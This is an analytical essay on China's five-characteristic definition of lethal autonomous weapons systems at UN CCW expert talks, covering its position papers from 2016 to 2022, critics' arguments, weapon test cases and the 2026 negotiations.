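# The debate over China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons

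## What China has told the United Nations about autonomous weapons

The United Nations uses the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that, roughly speaking, pick out and attack targets without a person directing them. Since 2018 China has said at UN talks in Geneva that such a weapon has five characteristics, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Critics object that hardly any real weapon fits this description, and some suspect that China intends this.

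Critics have made this complaint since the list appeared. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Elsa Kania, then a fellow of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that China had drawn the category so narrowly that a ban might legitimize the many weapons outside it. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum objected above all to China's demand that a weapon show all five characteristics at once before states prohibit it.

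### The treaty, the expert group and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose rules on particular weapons are set out in attached protocols. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, counts five protocols and notes that states can add more, so a ban on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is relevant to China's papers. In it, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers had reached the battlefield.

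States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to any party to the treaty, and the speakers are national delegations. Wareham (2018) counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

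The group works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Mako calls this an effective veto for every state. China can therefore block any definition it dislikes, but it cannot impose its own. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote. In November 2025, according to Mako, 156 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work. The resolution passed even though the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. In the expert group, a single objection would have blocked it.

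Delegations care about the definition because it determines what a ban would cover. In March 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the American delegate told the group that lethal autonomous weapons systems include weapons that states have used for decades, such as air defence systems and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Banning everything in so broad a category would outlaw equipment that armies already own, while banning a very narrow category might outlaw almost nothing. At the same session, Ireland proposed separating the definition from the ban by first describing the weapons broadly and then deciding which of them to prohibit. China has not always kept the two separate.

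### The 2016 position paper

In December 2016 China set out its views in the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). It offered no definition. It did insist that definition and scope were the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else, and it named the questions that states had to settle: how to measure levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and from remote control, and what part a human must play. On the last point China wanted something strict. It dismissed "meaningful human control", a phrase already common in the debate, as too vague to serve. (Mako describes China as holding to meaningful human control. In 2016, at least, China rejected the phrase by name.)

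In the paper, China strongly criticized the weapons themselves. It accepted that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, should in principle govern their use, but gave reasons to doubt that it could. China doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians. It said the weapon could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing the harm to civilians against the military gain, and that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for what the weapon did. China also did not think national reviews of new weapons would solve these problems, because states conduct them differently and the results are not binding. It therefore backed a new protocol with binding rules on how states use LAWS, and gave the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as the model.

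This paper describes indiscriminate killing as a danger of autonomous weapons, but a weapon does not have to be indiscriminate to count as autonomous under the paper's definition.

### April 2018: the five characteristics

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists China's next paper among the working papers of April 2018 under the title "Position Paper". According to Kania, China left its earlier support for a protocol out of the text and wrote instead of giving "full consideration" to the general legal norms that already apply, though its delegation called for a ban on use a few days later. The paper also introduced a list of five characteristics of LAWS.

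The first item on China's list is lethality. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum essay that restates the list, explains this as a payload large enough to kill. An unarmed surveillance drone is outside the category, however autonomously it flies.

The second element of China's definition is autonomy. Kania quotes China's description of it as "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Most of the definitions under discussion in Geneva cover only the moments when the weapon finds, chooses and attacks its target. China's covers the entire task, so on a literal reading it excludes a weapon if a person intervenes at any point.

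The third characteristic is impossibility of termination: "once started there is no way to terminate the device". A weapon meets this condition only if nobody is able to stop it after it starts. A weapon with an off switch does not meet it, even if the operator never uses the switch.

The fourth item on the 2018 list is "indiscriminate effect", which China explained by writing that the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This is the clearest change from 2016, because what was a concern about autonomous weapons became part of their definition. A machine that hunted for targets on its own but reliably spared civilians would not be a LAWS under the 2018 list, though under the 2016 reasoning it would have been an autonomous weapon with one of its legal problems solved.

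The last is evolution, meaning that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and comes to "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations". The wording most naturally describes learning that happens after the weapon is in use, and the new abilities must also surprise people. China did not say whether the expectations are the designer's or the commander's.

### August 2022: the same list with a different job

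China circulated its next paper on the subject, *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), in July 2022, and it became an official document of the expert group on 9 August. It lists the same five characteristics in the same order, though the English versions of the two papers differ slightly.

| Characteristic | Kania's quotations from 2018 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility of termination | no way to terminate "the device" | no way to terminate "the operation" |
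| Indiscriminate effect | "indiscriminate effect"; the device executes a "task" | "indiscriminate killing"; the device executes a "mission" |
| Evolution | "in a way exceeding human expectations" | "in a degree exceeding human expectations" |

The gloss on autonomy is identical, word for word. For lethality, the 2022 paper has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".

These differences don't support strong conclusions. China marked the July version "Unofficial Translation", so the change from "device" to "operation" may be a translator's choice. The change from "effect" to "killing" looks more significant, since a weapon can have indiscriminate effects, on houses or power lines for instance, without killing anyone, but it leaves the test about the same. The explanation under the old label already mentioned killing and maiming, which the new label fits better, and China had used the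 words "indiscriminate killing" in both of its earlier papers.

The more important change is in how China used the list. In 2018 it used the five characteristics to describe LAWS in general, but in 2022 it used them to describe only "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, while "acceptable" systems should be regulated. China added that this distinction would not hamper further work on the definition of LAWS. It had in effect adopted the separation that Ireland would later recommend.

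China also renewed its support for a binding text, but one covering fewer weapons. In 2016 it had wanted a protocol on the use of LAWS in general. In 2022 it wrote that states "could consider" following the example of the blinding-laser protocol to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". One paragraph earlier it had said that the characteristics of unacceptable systems should "include but not limited to" these five. The two phrases do not fit together easily, and the critics base their case on the "all of the five" wording.

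China gave its reasons more fully in this paper than in the earlier ones. It argued that the CCW does not exist to prohibit all conventional weapons and that moving the discussion away from lethality would be contrary to the treaty's goal. It also divided an attack into stages (observation, orientation, decision, action) and argued that a weapon which is autonomous at some of them need not have indiscriminate effects, so general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence. China conceded that the list was unfinished by inviting "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", arguably the two characteristics hardest to check from outside.

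### Whether the list still stands

Mako reported in March 2026 that China's threshold had stayed unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions, and that the group had seen no new working papers in early 2026. China's other statements from those months are consistent with that account but do little to confirm it. In its October 2025 *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), the delegation supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and said that states should first agree on working characterizations and scope, but it did not say what the characterization should be. A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, China praised the expert group and cited two of its own position papers on military AI as examples of its contribution, but not the 2022 paper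 that listed the five characteristics. Neither text repeats or amends that list.

Meanwhile, the group was converging on a different kind of definition. Its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes a LAWS as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. This definition is functional, meaning that it is based on what the weapon does. The draft leaves to later parts of the text whether anyone can stop the weapon, whether it spares civilians and whether it learns.

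China responded on 31 August 2026, at the start of the group's last session, according to a machine transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate found the paragraph broadly useful and asked for two changes. The first was to delete a sentence under which a weapon still counts as a LAWS when a human has programmed it or set a range of potential targets, because China feared that the sentence would cover missiles. The second was to add that LAWS are weapons designed to kill people and capable of doing so, which is a stricter form of China's lethality criterion. The delegate did not mention termination, indiscriminate killing or evolution in this speech.

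China appears to have got neither change. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record on 4 September, a few hours before the group finished, that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered wording about design purpose but had not adopted it. The chair also explained how to read the sentence China had wanted to delete, which indicates that it was still in the text. As the chair later told the treaty's parties at a United Nations meeting, the group adopted its report by consensus that night, which means no party, including China, blocked it.

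A functional definition that China did not block has replaced China's 2018 list as the definition of LAWS. The list is still the most detailed position China has published on which weapons to ban. Accepting the group's wording did not oblige China to abandon it, because the 2022 paper had already separated the definition of LAWS from the question of which weapons to prohibit. The states that met in November 2026 to review the treaty did not force a decision either. They agreed to more talks and, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

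## Whether the five characteristics describe any real weapon

The complaint that China's list is too narrow rests on four premises:

1. A weapon must have all five characteristics before China would ban it.
2. No military wants a weapon that it cannot stop.
3. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons.
4. Few weapons in service, if any, learn while they fight.

If all four are true, the ban that China suggested in 2022 would cover almost nothing, and certainly nothing that an army would miss.

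The critics built this argument in stages. In 2018 Kania pointed out that the definition would exclude a weapon that involves a little human participation and can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, as well as a weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, examined the characteristics themselves. She wrote that no military appeared interested in removing every possibility of termination, that a weapon with "indiscriminate effect" would by its nature violate the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that "evolution" seemed to mean machine learning that continues in the field. Mako's Lieber Institute article states the argument's first premise outright and adds that weapons that lack one or more of the five characteristics could still break the law, for instance by failing to recognize civilians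 in cluttered surroundings.

The critics' argument depends mostly on its first premise, that a weapon must have all five characteristics to fit the definition. If that is true, they need only one of their other three premises, because a single characteristic that no real weapon has is enough to exclude every real weapon. Those three premises show much less if a weapon can qualify with fewer characteristics.

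### Must a weapon have all five?

The critics rely on the "all of the five" wording in China's 2022 paper, but China also wrote in that paper that the list was "not limited to" the five. A defender of China could cite the second phrase to argue that the list is open and the ban is therefore wider than critics think.

If the five characteristics are all requirements, the words "not limited to" can only narrow the ban or leave it unchanged, because any characteristic added to the list would be another requirement. For example, if China added a sixth requirement that the weapon be able to move, a stationary gun with the other five characteristics would no longer be banned.

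Delegations faced the same question of whether a weapon must meet every criterion when they drafted their own definition. The chair had restored "identify" alongside "select and engage", so a weapon had to perform all three functions to fall under the definition. According to a United Nations transcript of the March 2026 session, Panama feared that this could exclude most of the systems it hoped to regulate, and suggested inserting "and/or". Ireland called the dispute the "cumulative approach debate".

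China cannot have meant that any one of the five characteristics is sufficient. If it had, lethality alone would qualify a weapon, and China would have proposed a ban on rifles and artillery. But it wrote in the same paper that the CCW is not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons.

A more generous reading, between the two, is that the five characteristics together describe the plainest case, and some other combination may also be unacceptable. The wording allows this, since China wrote that systems with all five "clearly" carry significant humanitarian risks, not that only those systems do. But China named no other combination in its paper, so a state that wanted to ban a weapon with four of the five could not quote the paper in support.

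Chinese specialists also seem to read the list as a set of requirements. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from a working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), restates China's view that unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The verb "meet" suggests that the characteristics are requirements. The glossary is not a government document and the English verb may be a translator's choice, so it adds only modest support to the cumulative reading, which the 2022 text already strongly favours.

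### Five test cases

The table compares five kinds of weapon with four of the five characteristics, leaving out lethality because all of the weapons can kill. Models within each kind differ, and the last row is hypothetical. Some entries would be hard to settle even for a particular model because, as Kania notes, outsiders cannot readily judge a weapon's autonomy from its appearance.

| Weapon | No human involvement during the task | Impossible to stop | Indiscriminate | Learns beyond expectations |
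|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered landmine | Yes, once laid, though China may call it automatic rather than autonomous | Usually; some models deactivate themselves | Yes, anyone can set it off | No |
| Anti-radar loitering munition with no data link | Yes, once launched | Yes | Doubtful: it attacks only radars but cannot tell who is beside them | No |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Doubtful: the crew supervises it | No | Doubtful: it goes by speed and course, and could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat | No |
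| Drone with target recognition fixed before launch | Depends on whether a person approves the strike | Depends on its radio link | Not by design, but recognition can fail | No |
| Weapon agent that keeps a memory of its encounters | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Possibly |

The landmine comes closest of the existing weapons to meeting the definition. It arguably has four of the five characteristics and lacks only the ability to learn. This is odd for a list meant to identify the dangers of artificial intelligence, but perhaps not a serious problem, since the CCW already has a protocol that restricts mines.

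The anti-radar munition casts doubt on the critics' second premise. It circles over an area until a radar switches on, then dives at the signal. A version with no data link cannot be recalled, and neither can an artillery shell. So armies do accept weapons they cannot stop, provided the weapon's flight is short or its targets are limited. They presumably do not want a machine that keeps fighting for days despite an order to return. China did not distinguish between these two cases or explain whether a drone with a stop command counts as unstoppable when the enemy is jamming its radio.

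The critics are right about the law on indiscriminate weapons, but a treaty can still add to an existing prohibition. The blinding-laser protocol, China's model, forbids states to transfer the lasers as well as to use them. It is unclear how much the ban China proposes would add. Kania reported that in April 2018 the Chinese delegation stressed that the ban it wanted was limited to use, and in 2022 China did not specify whether a prohibition would extend to making or selling the weapons. The expert group's December 2025 draft included a paragraph that called for states to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring systems that they could not use lawfully, but the chair removed it in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, and the chair worried that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

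The premise about learning is harder to check. Neither Kania nor Mako names a weapon in service that learns in combat, and militaries have good reasons to avoid one. Kania mentions that an enemy could manipulate the learning process. For example, the enemy could show the weapon decoys until it stopped attacking real tanks. Learning would also complicate legal review, because the weapon would soon differ from the version a state had tested and approved.

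An army can get much of the benefit without these risks by recording what its drones see, retraining the recognition software at a base, and testing the new version before loading it for the next flight. The fleet improves with experience, but each drone flies with fixed software and so does not "learn autonomously" in China's sense. "Few, if any" is therefore a reasonable summary of the public evidence. "None" would be too strong because militaries publish little about their software.

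A weapon agent with a memory could change this. It might store notes on how past targets behaved and use them in the next engagement, without anyone retraining it. It might still not satisfy China's wording, which requires the new abilities to exceed human expectations, because an engineer who builds a machine to learn expects it to learn. The CISS glossary's wording, "exceeding human prediction", is easier to satisfy because the engineer may expect learning in general without predicting what the machine will learn. But even an agent that met this requirement would fall outside the ban if its operators could switch it off.

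### Definitions by function

Other governments have mostly avoided these puzzles by defining autonomous weapons by what they do. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its test, as Kania quotes it, is whether a weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. The 2023 revision kept this test and expressly included weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The ship's gun therefore counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive, though its off switch is enough to exclude it from China's list.

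The expert group's definition is of the same type, though its wording changed between December 2025 and September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, sets out the final version. A LAWS is now one or more weapons and other technology "operating together", which must be able to find, choose and attack a target by itself "in a way that results in loss of life". The main sentence of the December draft did not mention loss of life. China therefore got part of the lethality wording it had requested on 31 August, since the definition now includes the capability to kill but does not require that the system be designed to kill.

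The group also had to decide how much of the target selection the weapon must do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that a system still counts if humans give it a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to attack. The chair contrasted this with personnel picking a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. France's delegate had similarly said in March that munitions would not be autonomous enough to be covered if a human selects their target.

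Under this test, the anti-radar munition is a LAWS because it chooses among the radars it finds. The ship's gun in automatic mode also qualifies, assuming it can kill people, as does the drone if it picks its own targets. The landmine is debatable because a pressure plate does not obviously identify anything. The test therefore covers equipment already on warships, whereas no existing weapon clearly has all five characteristics in China's definition.

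China's fear of overly broad rules has some basis, because the functional approach may cover too much. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, focuses on the words "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, each could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute, and states might then have to put it through a legal review of new weapons.

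The breadth of a definition matters less, though, when the definition is not itself a ban. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) addresses several of the dangers on China's list separately. Under the draft, states may not use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. A weapon that fails on one of these points falls short of the draft even if it satisfies the others, whereas China's list would prohibit only a weapon that has all five characteristics.

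In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, defended the group's definition and asked for a broader ban covering any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people. The ban would apply whether or not the weapon learned or anyone could stop it.

Some of this disagreement comes from different worries about the same machines. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was published a year before China's list. It points out that each definition covers some concerns and omits others, and that a state's preferred definition depends on what it is concerned about. China's list suits someone worried about a machine that escapes human control altogether, but is of little use to someone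 worried about a machine that obeys its operators and attacks the wrong people.

### China's answer, and the weapons in between

Besides its argument that broad bans could weaken legitimate defence, China gave other reasons in 2022 for keeping the prohibition narrow. It argued that autonomy makes a force less dependent on human and external resources and helps weapons adapt and survive on the battlefield. It also said that military AI should help reduce casualties among combatants and protect civilians, and that general prohibitions might undermine countries' right to use the technology peacefully. China therefore wanted rules that vary with the scenario and the degree of autonomy. It also wanted the expert group to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people.

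Weapons outside the definition would still be regulated. China said acceptable systems could be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the systems must comply with the rules on distinguishing civilians, on proportionality and on precautions. Those who develop and use them must be trained. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, made the same demand in broader terms, saying that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).

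Critics sometimes underrate this answer. A weapon that falls outside the ban because it has an off switch would still have to comply with the law of armed conflict, and China's conditions for the acceptable class are in places stricter than the December draft. For example, the draft would accept a weapon that disables itself after a set time, while China requires that humans be able to suspend it at any time.

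One part of the answer is inconsistent. China wrote that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concerns, and gave reconnaissance drones as an example, but two paragraphs later it listed observation as the first link in that chain. A drone that wrongly reports a wedding party as a column of fighters endangers the guests even if it never fires.

The larger difficulty is that many possible weapons are in neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable class. Among lethal weapons, each of the four remaining characteristics is either present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations. China would prohibit only the combination with all four. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, stoppable and able to discriminate, so three of the four must be absent. Learning might be allowed or not, so at most two combinations are acceptable. That leaves at least 13 in neither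 class. Some of these may never exist as weapons, but the anti-radar munition with no data link already does. Nobody can suspend it, so it is not acceptable, but it also falls outside the unacceptable class if it discriminates well enough to be lawful.

China may have meant its conditions for acceptable systems to apply to every weapon it did not propose to ban. Mako reads the scheme this way, and China wrote of dividing autonomous weapons into two categories, which suggests that it saw no gap between them. The munition would then belong to the regulated category but break one of its conditions. China has not explained whether the munition's owner would have to withdraw it, add a data link or do nothing.

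Under China's 2022 paper, the state that owns a weapon would largely decide for itself how to classify it. China wrote that countries should set "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for acceptable systems, according to their national situations. It proposed case studies, workshops and exchanges of practice, but no inspections and no common standard for what counts as human control. States already review their own new weapons under existing law. Mako observes that China, like the other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews. China itself objected to relying on such national reviews in 2016.

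## Whether the ambiguity is deliberate

Critics often accuse China of having both a narrow definition and an ambiguous policy, but these are separate charges. A definition can cover almost nothing and still be clear. If no real weapon has all five of China's characteristics, that shows China wants a very small ban, but not that it is being vague. A government that wanted to stay vague would be unlikely to have published a list.

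The charge of strategic ambiguity, or deliberate vagueness that keeps a state's options open, therefore depends mostly on the rest of China's policy. China has been less precise about what its ban would forbid, when it would sign a treaty, and how much control people must keep over weapons that stay legal.

### What China has left open

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it wished to negotiate a protocol banning the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Kania reports that the delegation stressed it meant use only, which would leave China free to develop and build such weapons. This limit is consistent with the treaty's full title, which refers to prohibitions or restrictions "on the use" of certain conventional weapons, but it makes the ban weak. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of poison gas in war, and several countries that joined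 it kept stocks of gas for decades.

"Use only" is clear, but "fully autonomous" is ambiguous. Most listeners would take it to mean any weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself, though readers of China's position paper from a few days earlier might think of a weapon that also kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop. Kania points out that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. If China meant the broader definition, it was asking the world not to use something its own air force was trying to obtain. There was no conflict under the narrower definition, because the ban would not cover a swarm that its operators could recall.

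China has also become vaguer about timing. In October 2019, in a statement that Kania quotes, its delegation called a binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons "necessary". By 2024, according to Mako's Lieber Institute article, China supported one only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In October 2025 the phrase was "when the conditions are mature". Settling the definition first is reasonable, and China had asked for it as early as 2016. But the group decides by consensus, so China can prevent the conditions from being met by withholding its agreement. A government could use this phrase whether it wanted a treaty soon or never wanted one.

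Mako's use of "meaningful human control" makes China's policy sound more definite than it is. The wording Mako quotes from Chinese texts, "always under human control" and "appropriate" human involvement, is no more precise than the phrase China rejected in 2016.

In 2022, China set one minimum requirement for acceptable weapons, which is that people must be able to suspend them at any time. This leaves open whether a person must approve each attack (a human "in the loop") or may watch and intervene if something goes wrong (a human "on the loop"). Mako thinks China's position is closer to the second. If so, one operator with a stop button might supervise two hundred drones, and it is unclear whether China would count that as control.

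### The argument for intent

The critics argue that China's statements allow several readings, and that China could clarify them but has not. In their view, this vagueness lets China get credit for supporting a ban while its armed forces go on developing autonomous weapons. They conclude that the vagueness must be deliberate.

Kania's April 2020 claim that China has not clarified its position is weaker now, because in 2022 China explained which systems it would prohibit and set conditions for the rest. But it did not settle the questions about timing and the degree of control, which it has had several years to do. The weaker part of the argument is the inference that the ambiguity is deliberate because it is useful. Governments often benefit from vagueness that nobody planned, for example when officials cannot agree on anything clearer.

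In 2018 Kania wrote that China "might be strategically ambiguous" to gain flexibility, and thought it "worth considering" whether the aim was to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion is more sensitive to these weapons. By 2020 Kania expressed little doubt, writing that China's diplomatic proclamations had contradicted its apparent intentions and that its definition was "convoluted enough" to exclude the weapons that most militaries were developing.

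Part of the new evidence concerned exports. In November 2019, a month after China's call for a binding instrument, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as capable of full autonomy. The advertisements suggest that Beijing was not discouraging the trade, though they are poor evidence of what the drones could do.

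Kania also cited "legal warfare", a doctrine of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. In legal warfare, a country uses law to make its opponent look illegitimate and to restrict what the opponent can do, while escaping restriction itself. Kania attributed this approach to the military in 2018, then used it in 2020 to characterize China's approach to international law as a whole. That is a large extension, because diplomats present China's case in Geneva, and military doctrine does not automatically guide them.

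Legal warfare also explains only part of what China did. Supporting a ban that Washington opposes could embarrass Washington, which is consistent with the doctrine. But a ban that covers almost no real weapon would not restrict American weapons. If China had mainly wanted to restrict them, it should have backed a broad ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, which would have covered air defence systems and loitering munitions that the United States already owns. China argued against broad prohibitions, presumably because it wants some of the same weapons.

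Ellis (2026) used a more systematic method in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taipei. Ellis coded 31 documents line by line by theme, 15 for the international arena and 16 for the domestic one, and compared the two sets. The thesis concludes that China tailors its language to its audience as "an intentional hedging strategy", which lets it project commitment to regulation abroad while keeping flexibility at home.

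This method can show that the two sets of documents differ, but it cannot easily show that anyone planned the difference. Ellis's bibliography lists Foreign Ministry statements alongside articles by various writers in the PLA's newspaper, and a foreign ministry and an army newspaper would probably stress different things in any country. Coding American or French documents the same way would help, because a much smaller gap there would suggest that China's is more than the usual difference between diplomats and soldiers.

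### How China explains the same choices

Chinese officials present their policy as caution. In its 2018 paper, quoted by Kania, China opposed any "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI, which is a reason for leaving development out of a ban. It also called on all countries to take precautions and refrain from indiscriminate use against civilians, and it described human-machine interaction as a way to prevent killing by weapons that had escaped human control. According to Mako, Chinese delegations speak of balancing humanitarian principles with legitimate security needs.

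These are reasons for a limited ban, and perhaps for adopting it slowly, but they do not explain why China has left the required degree of human control so open. A government that wants a balance can still say where it lies, for instance by stating whether a person must approve each target.

### Other explanations

China may also be keeping its definition vague as a bargaining tactic. For most of this period the states in Geneva had not agreed on a definition, and a country that reveals early the minimum it would accept may find that the others treat it as the starting point for further demands. But a country that is bargaining wants a deal in the end, so one would expect China to become more specific, or to concede some points, as the talks advanced.

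China's behaviour in the expert group's last session fits this fairly well. It asked for two changes to the definition, got part of one, and let the text through, though it could have blocked it. Kania recalls that in 2017 China reportedly rejected the final report of a UN group on information security, which contributed to the collapse of those talks.

Another possibility is that the Foreign Ministry and the PLA want different things and use vague language because both can accept it. Kania wrote in 2018 that there might be "daylight" between the diplomats and the military. China publicized its drone contest on the day it called for a ban, 13 April 2018, which supports this explanation slightly because a government running a careful campaign would probably have avoided the overlap. But the defence ministry's spokesperson now uses the same phrase about human control as the diplomats, so the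 two institutions coordinate at least their slogans. Better evidence of a split would be diplomats withdrawing or correcting a statement after the military objected.

Outsiders may find such evidence hard to interpret even if they get it. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the head of the Russian delegation at the November 2026 review conference reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates in the corridors suspected a tactic, but a real lack of authority and a pretended one look much the same to other negotiators.

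China's leaders may also be sincerely worried about losing control of machines. Kania thought the PLA unlikely to unleash fully autonomous weapons, partly because it answers to the Communist Party and has a tradition of centralized command. To illustrate how unpredictable software can embarrass the Party, she mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. She also cites research by Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

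This worry would explain why China's list describes a runaway machine. It explains the vagueness less well, because a government that feared such machines should want clear rules, at least for its own forces. Kania wrote in 2020 that the PLA had no known equivalent of the American directive on autonomy in weapons and had published no policy on how it tests such weapons. If China published binding rules like these, the case that it is sincere would be much stronger.

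Finally, China may be doing what other powers do. Kania wrote that, "like other major powers", it did not seem eager to restrict itself. The American position on human control is no clearer than the Chinese one. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States rejected the term "human control" at the expert group's March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It would be hard to say what a commander must do to meet that standard. China's wording is at least compatible with what the vast majority of states have asked for.

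The United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had all explicitly rejected proposals for a ban by April 2018, according to Kania, while China gave conditional support. Conditional support earns a state more credit than a refusal and may commit it to just as little. This is the part of the charge of deliberate ambiguity that still holds when China is compared with other powers.

Some of China's vagueness is almost certainly deliberate, in the limited sense that China has chosen not to name a date or a test for supporting a treaty. It made its support depend on "ripe" conditions one year and "mature" ones the next. The evidence does not show whether it did so to protect particular weapons programmes, to keep something to trade in negotiations, or to avoid an argument at home, and China may have had more than one of these motives.

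### China's votes and the 2026 talks

Much of China's conduct is as noncommittal as its wording, though conduct should be better evidence. Mako reports that in November 2025 China abstained on draft resolution L.41, the General Assembly text that urged the expert group to finish its work. China neither backed the text, as its declared support for a treaty would suggest, nor joined the United States and Russia in opposing it. It may have abstained to keep its options open, but it may also have thought the conditions were not yet mature, or its ministries may have disagreed.

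The expert group's work in 2026 tested China more directly. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session, according to Varella. When the group adopted its report in September, states had a working characterization of LAWS, which met part of the condition China had set a year earlier. They had not settled which weapons a treaty should prohibit, so China could still argue that the conditions were immature. If China had meant the condition only as an excuse, November would have been a natural time to make that argument.

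According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian reported that China, Iran, and European and NATO states had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. That may not mean much. The same account lists France, Germany and the United Kingdom among the states that resisted a binding law and preferred a nonbinding agreement, so a state could apparently be willing to have a protocol but reluctant to be bound by it.

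The resistance that decided the outcome came from Russia and the United States. Løvold describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support at the start of the week but lost its substance as the two countries gradually weakened the text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the text.

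This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that China is working to prevent any treaty, because Russia's objections meant China could support a protocol knowing it would not have to sign one. The next round may reveal more. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries now have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. If Russia and the United States dropped their opposition in that time, China would have to accept a text or raise objections of its own.

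### The understanding between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes it in two ways. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different standards. A drone that found and destroyed a single lorry without human involvement would break the first but might well satisfy the second, since few people would call destroying one lorry a major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained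 how the understanding will work.

Beijing's version is even more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention weapons, military decisions or an agreement.

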